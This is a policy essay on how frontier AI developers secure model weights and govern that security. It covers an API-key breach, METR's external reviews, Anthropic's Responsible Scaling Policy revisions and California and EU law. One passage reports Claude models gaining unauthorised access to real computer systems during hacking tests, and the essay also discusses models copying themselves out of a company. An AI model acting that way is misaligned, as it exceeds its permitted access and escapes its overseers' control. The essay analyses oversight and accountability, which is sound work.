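In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, fixed the flaw the same day and said nobody had accessed any weights.

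An API key lets its holder query a model but not copy it, so the incident does not show that Anthropic failed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. But the attackers reached Anthropic's most closely held model through a supplier, and suppliers are one of the routes to the weights that Anthropic listed in 2025. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but it took much longer to find out. A thief who went unnoticed for two weeks could take a whole model even under the 20-megabit cap in the earlier hypothetical example. Anthropic presumably watches traffic from its weight servers more closely than it watched that platform, but it has published nothing that would let anyone confirm this.

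Other security incidents involve the models' own actions rather than theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the earliest known case was about three months old. The office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

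Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

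Although none of these incidents involved stolen weights, they bear on weight security because Anthropic wrongly believed for months that an environment had no route to the internet. The same kind of mistake could defeat a limit on outgoing data, which works only if the company knows every route out. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to assemble evidence for somebody else, which is a good argument for outside review.

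### What METR has examined

METR has repeatedly reviewed developers' risk assessments since 2025:

- **October 2025.** METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and other internal material.
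- **February and March 2026.** For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models.
- **March 2026.** METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text.
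- **The February 2026 Risk Report.** For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the section's conclusion inadequately supported.
- **October 2026.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of one section of the August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version.

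None of these reviews was meant to assess whether a criminal gang or a corporate spy could steal the weights. The closest they come is assessing whether a model might copy itself out of the company. Anthropic counts weight security among the barriers to such an escape, and the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that it gave METR has an appendix on weight security. METR has therefore probably read more about Anthropic's weight security than the public has. But a low risk of escape doesn't show that the security is strong, because the model may just be unlikely to try, and a reviewer working from documents cannot test the security.

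The reviews show that an outsider with access will sometimes disagree in public, as METR did over automated research. But much depends on the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Readers know this because METR told them, and they would have found it much harder to learn about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

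Evaluators' terms of access improved that autumn. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had opened its internal systems to METR researchers. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, covers six METR staff and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

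| Arrangement | Access | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Yes, though it did not | Anything, though it removed nothing |
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No | Narrow categories of information |
| OpenAI and four assessors, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

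Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have less freedom to publish, but Anthropic can redact METR's reports too. When METR published an assessment in November of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would probably redact even more from an assessment of weight security. METR could still publish its conclusion, and readers would be relying on METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's. That would be an improvement, because METR has much less to gain from a favourable answer, although it needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access.

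With employee-like access, METR could also run the test Greenblatt recommended to Anthropic's staff, which is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves. For a serious attempt, METR would want help from professional penetration testers, because it and OpenAI's three other assessors are known mainly for studying how models behave and what happens inside them.

For weight security, developers' reluctance to grant access now looks like a bigger obstacle to outside audits than a lack of capable auditors. In 2024 people in the field disagreed about this, and some doubted that any outside body could audit a developer's safety commitments. But firms already test networks for banks and governments, and in 2026 two AI developers showed that they can give outsiders access. Neither has yet published an outsider's verdict on whether it meets its own security standard.

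### What a company could publish safely

Developers say they withhold details because these would help attackers, but they may also do so for commercial reasons. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic showed METR everything it had removed and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This kind of review is a sensible way to stop a company from using security as an excuse to hide embarrassing information.

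Redaction can weaken a security claim. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, but redacts the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A reader who sees "two-party approval" on the list has to assume that some qualification more likely than not applies to it. The list on its own therefore supports much less than it seems to, although Anthropic was right to admit that the caveats exist and may well be right that they would help a thief.

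Anthropic published other unflattering statements about weight security in the same report. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel ways of breaking in. It also expected its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security was unevenly developed. That statement supports Habryka's and Karnofsky's shared premise that the hosts' security matters, without telling a thief how to steal the weights.

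The useful distinction is between how well a defence performs and where it is weak. A gang gains little from learning that two people must approve every request for the weights, but a great deal from learning which machine is exempt. Several facts that critics have asked for, or would need, are of the first kind:

| What a company could publish | What outsiders would learn | Why it would help a thief little |
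|---|---|---|
| Rounded numbers of people who can request the weights and who can approve a request | Whether the insider exclusion covers dozens of people or thousands | It identifies nobody |
| The minimum time needed to copy out a full model under the data limits | Whether the limits delay a thief by hours or weeks | "At least a week" does not reveal the exact limit or the exits |
| The number of open exceptions that involve weights, and the age of the oldest | Whether forgotten copies and bypasses are piling up | It does not say where they are |
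| The length, starting point and result of the last outside attack exercise | How much a failed attack is worth as evidence | The company can fix the faults before it publishes |
| The date when someone last checked that each control runs everywhere it should | Whether a gap like the one in the classifiers could have lasted for months | It does not explain how to switch a control off |

Some of these figures would help attackers a little. Attackers who knew there were only ten approvers might try to find their names, so a company could reasonably give a range. The larger difficulty is that the company would supply the numbers and could be wrong without knowing it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic would sincerely have reported that its classifiers were running. An outsider with access would have to check the figures against the systems themselves, including older ones that people may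 forget to mention.

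## What binds a company to a security tier it has announced?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own safety policies and can rewrite them. An outsider who confirms that a company has reached its announced tier therefore learns little about the company's security next year, unless something stops the company from lowering the tier. Until 2026, the companies themselves had set the main obstacles to doing so.

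### Exits that depend on rivals

All three companies reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened this exception in the policy's second version. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

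OpenAI attached stricter conditions to the equivalent clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Proof needed | None specified | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
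| Effect on risk | Anthropic's own addition would be small | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
| How far safeguards can fall | No limit stated | They must stay more protective than the rival's |
| What the company must do in public | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate | Announce the change and share information showing that it is still more protective |

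OpenAI's version is better because it sets a floor. But the floor is hard to apply to weight security, since a company can't easily confirm how well a rival guards its weights or prove that its own defences are stronger.

Google DeepMind's normal process allows it to depart from the security tiers it has announced. Its February 2025 framework recommended that the whole industry adopt the mitigations that work only if everyone adopts them, and warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others did. Later versions let the company accept a risk when its security matches that of comparable models, even if no rival has acted recklessly.

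All these clauses rest on a sensible idea, that one company's extra security prevents less harm if its rivals are careless. But each company can cite its rivals to justify lowering its safeguards, and doing so gives those rivals a reason to lower theirs.

### Who can change the text

Anthropic could also lower a requirement by amending the policy, without using the clause about rivals. Under version 2.2, the board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences. Anthropic did not have to wait for a set period or get an outsider's consent, so it could narrow the insider footnote eight days before relying on it.

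Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the amendment procedure, except that Anthropic may now publish a change on the day it takes effect. Only the Responsible Scaling Officer now interprets unclear wording, whereas previously the chief executive could too. The policy also drops the promise to clarify ambiguities in the next update.

Anthropic had earlier changed a rule that it had failed to meet. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four ways in which it had not met the letter of the policy. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and the longer interval was probably an improvement. Its two lessons were that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into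 our policies" and that it should track compliance better.

The board is the main internal check on amendments. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic explained that the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a board they mostly choose is a more credible check than one investors choose. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

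Staff now have somewhat better ways to object. Since February 2026 they have been able to report suspected violations to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can also ask informally whether something might be a violation, which helps when the policy's wording is unclear.

### What version 3 replaced

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had previously described as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new text does not contain that commitment. According to GovAI, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change in version 3 was the move away from implied promises to pause.

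Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put protection against capable states in the second category. For models that could help well-resourced teams develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that greatly speed up AI research, it recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Of these recommendations, the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

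Anthropic did not rule out delaying its models. It made three promises that depend on competitors, two of which could require a delay:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research.
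- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

GovAI's analysis describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. The first two promises apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models or safety work, much of which they keep secret. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race with several secretive companies.

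In return, Anthropic promised more information. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and say when its safeguards have changed. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The old clause about rivals did not require the Trust's approval.

Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects it had promised and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed another goal, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the outsiders in its bounty programme. These goals called for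 Anthropic to start research and test its misuse safeguards, but not to reach any particular level of security for its model weights.

Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers then see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, but not confidential details. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

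By December 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3 four times:

- **2 April.** It clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.
- **29 April.** It gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- **26 May.** It rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.
- **8 July.** It changed the AI research threshold again. It also began sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

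The April and July changes to external review and redactions make the policy slightly more demanding. Letting fewer people read unredacted reports has a security justification, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice if a public version is misleading.

### What became of ASL-3

Anthropic still promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It says the details may change but the measures will remain at least as robust. Williams and Freund therefore concluded that the company had lowered its commitments to future safeguards but had not lowered any existing ones.

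That seems right as a description of Anthropic's defences in February 2026, but the commitment is harder to test without the old list of attackers and criteria. The new policy refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls", and readers must look in the Risk Reports for the attackers and the controls. A critic alleging a breach would have to show that Anthropic's security had weakened overall, without knowing how strong it was to begin with.

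Anthropic also dropped the old consequences for missing the standard, which could include deleting the weights and pausing training. A GovAI analysis found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause under version 3 if it could not keep the commitments it had made only for itself.

Its advice to other developers is weaker than its own promise. For this kind of weapons risk, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights". That is closer to its old ASL-2 standard, which aimed to thwart most opportunistic attackers, than to ASL-3. Developers must also make a strong argument that theft will not make catastrophic harm by small groups much more likely, which could require stronger security. But a company with roughly SL2 security could plausibly claim to follow the recommendation.

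### The case for the rewrite, and against it

Anthropic gave three connected reasons. Evidence on biological risk was unclear, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. And the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having them.

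Its example for the third reason was SL5, which RAND judged currently impossible. That supports dropping a promise to reach SL5 more than dropping one to reach SL4. Anthropic now recommends SL4 to everyone, so it presumably thinks companies could reach it if they all slowed down enough.

Anthropic also thought the need to comply with the old policy had usefully pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky's doubts about the policy's focus on weights suggest, though, that a fixed target can make a company spend money on the wrong thing. But a target that the company can move whenever it becomes expensive won't make it spend much. The Roadmap is meant to solve this by setting ambitious goals that Anthropic can reach, and Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

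In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also admitted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Both points are fair, since the policy did include the warning, but in a footnote, while the commitment was in the opening paragraph.

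Researchers at GovAI first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite of its rules, then came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept its promise to pause but used the clause about rivals instead of pausing, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger costly safeguards. The researchers concluded that it was better to be honest about these limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow.

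They still had several objections:

- A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect.
- Many developers copied Anthropic's first policy and might copy its retreat, without the new reports.
- Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.
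- It could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before it deploys especially capable models.
- If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing for it harder.

The fourth objection is the strongest, because those promises would have placed little burden on Anthropic and would not have required it to stop while its rivals continued.

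On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold, along with the requirement for a written case on misaligned models. The public lost little information, because Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 and Risk Reports cover similar topics. But Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

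### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The rewrite mattered most for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, in the second amendment to its share-sale filing, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met its threshold for such acceleration. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

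Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, AI R&D-5. The table compares it with the one in force in November.

| | AI R&D-5, version 2.2 | Automated R&D, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | AI's aggregate capabilities |
| Normal pace | The average from early 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year | Both the pace expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended pace seen without it |
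| Required pace | Two years of normal progress in one year, or about 1,000-fold | Double both of those rates |
| Do forecasts count? | Yes ("observed or projected") | Yes ("observe or expect") |
| Test of the cause | The model must be able to cause the acceleration, but the numerical test does not check this | Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely |
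| Another way to cross it | None | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| Anthropic's own security duty | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | Ambitious security research and comprehensive monitoring, but no higher security level |
| Recommendation to the industry | Adopt the same safeguards | About SL4, with protection against insiders who have the most access |

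The newer test is stricter in some ways because it also covers the cause and what will happen next. Both tests define "double" the same way. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is nine-fold a year, so double the rate is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

A figure from METR shows how close the call was in the summer. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. If that had been the acceleration relative to the old 35-fold baseline, one year's progress would have been

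35^1.97 ≈ 1,100-fold.

METR's factor is above the rounded threshold of 1,000-fold in version 2.2 but below the exact figure of 1,225-fold. It uses a different measure and baseline, so it does not show that the old threshold had been crossed. Still, rounding could have determined whether a security duty requiring years of work applied. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the current threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

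If version 2.2 had still applied, the announcement of 10 November would probably have triggered AI R&D-5, since a forecast was enough to trigger it. The main doubt is whether a doubling in capabilities would also appear as a doubling in effective compute. If triggered, AI R&D-5 would have required a standard that protects Anthropic's weights from states, and Anthropic expected that even ASL-4 might not be enough. Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer could yet stop states that use novel methods. It would have had to pause, invoke the clause about rivals or amend the policy.

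Under version 3.4, Anthropic can continue with ASL-3 security, which still applies because of the weapons threshold. It also plans to log all critical AI development and search the records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. These measures could help catch a thief, but Anthropic does not claim that they would stop a capable state.

The provisions for highly capable models may not all apply yet. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that the model did not appear to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. External review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic reached its conclusion without identifying such a model. It separately lists external review among its plans for when the threshold is met. The next Risk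 Report is due by mid-February 2027 and must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations.

The episode gives some support to GovAI's point about incentives. Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold before it had a model that clearly did so. It would have had strong reasons not to announce this if doing so had required security that could withstand attacks by states. The new policy required less security, which made it easier for Anthropic to be candid.

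Anthropic may change the policy again. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, said Anthropic was considering a revision to keep the development of frontier models under human control. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer of frontier models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders, but the law does not set a level of protection. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons. It could still narrow a commitment shortly before relying on it, as Anthropic did in May 2025, if it explained why.

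SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might have a good defence if it sincerely but wrongly believed its safeguards were running everywhere, but would have a weaker one if it announced a tier without checking.

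Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so damage to its reputation would probably matter more than a fine.

Whether a company is legally bound to a tier it has announced depends largely on which document counts as its legal framework. Anthropic addresses its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls the RSP voluntary. Breaking a promise in the RSP might therefore not violate the duty to follow the legal framework, although a misleading statement about the RSP could still break the law. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its legal document, which makes the two harder to separate.

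The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the code, a company must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's public policies do not define this. The company must also implement its framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but it only has to publish a summary, and only where necessary. A regulator may therefore be able to check a company's defences against the attackers it has named, even when the public cannot.

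| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Level of weight security | Chosen by the company | "Adequate", with the attackers specified under the code |
| Following the framework | Required by law | Promised by companies that sign the code |
| Misleading statements | Prohibited, including public ones | Punishable when made in response to the Commission's requests for information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

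The European penalty is large enough to affect a company's decisions. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, for example, could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The European Commission gained the power to impose the penalty only in August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither law appears to have produced a public penalty over weight security by early December 2026. The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over the break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Such investigations could examine how well the companies isolate their models, but the break-ins did not involve stolen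 weights.
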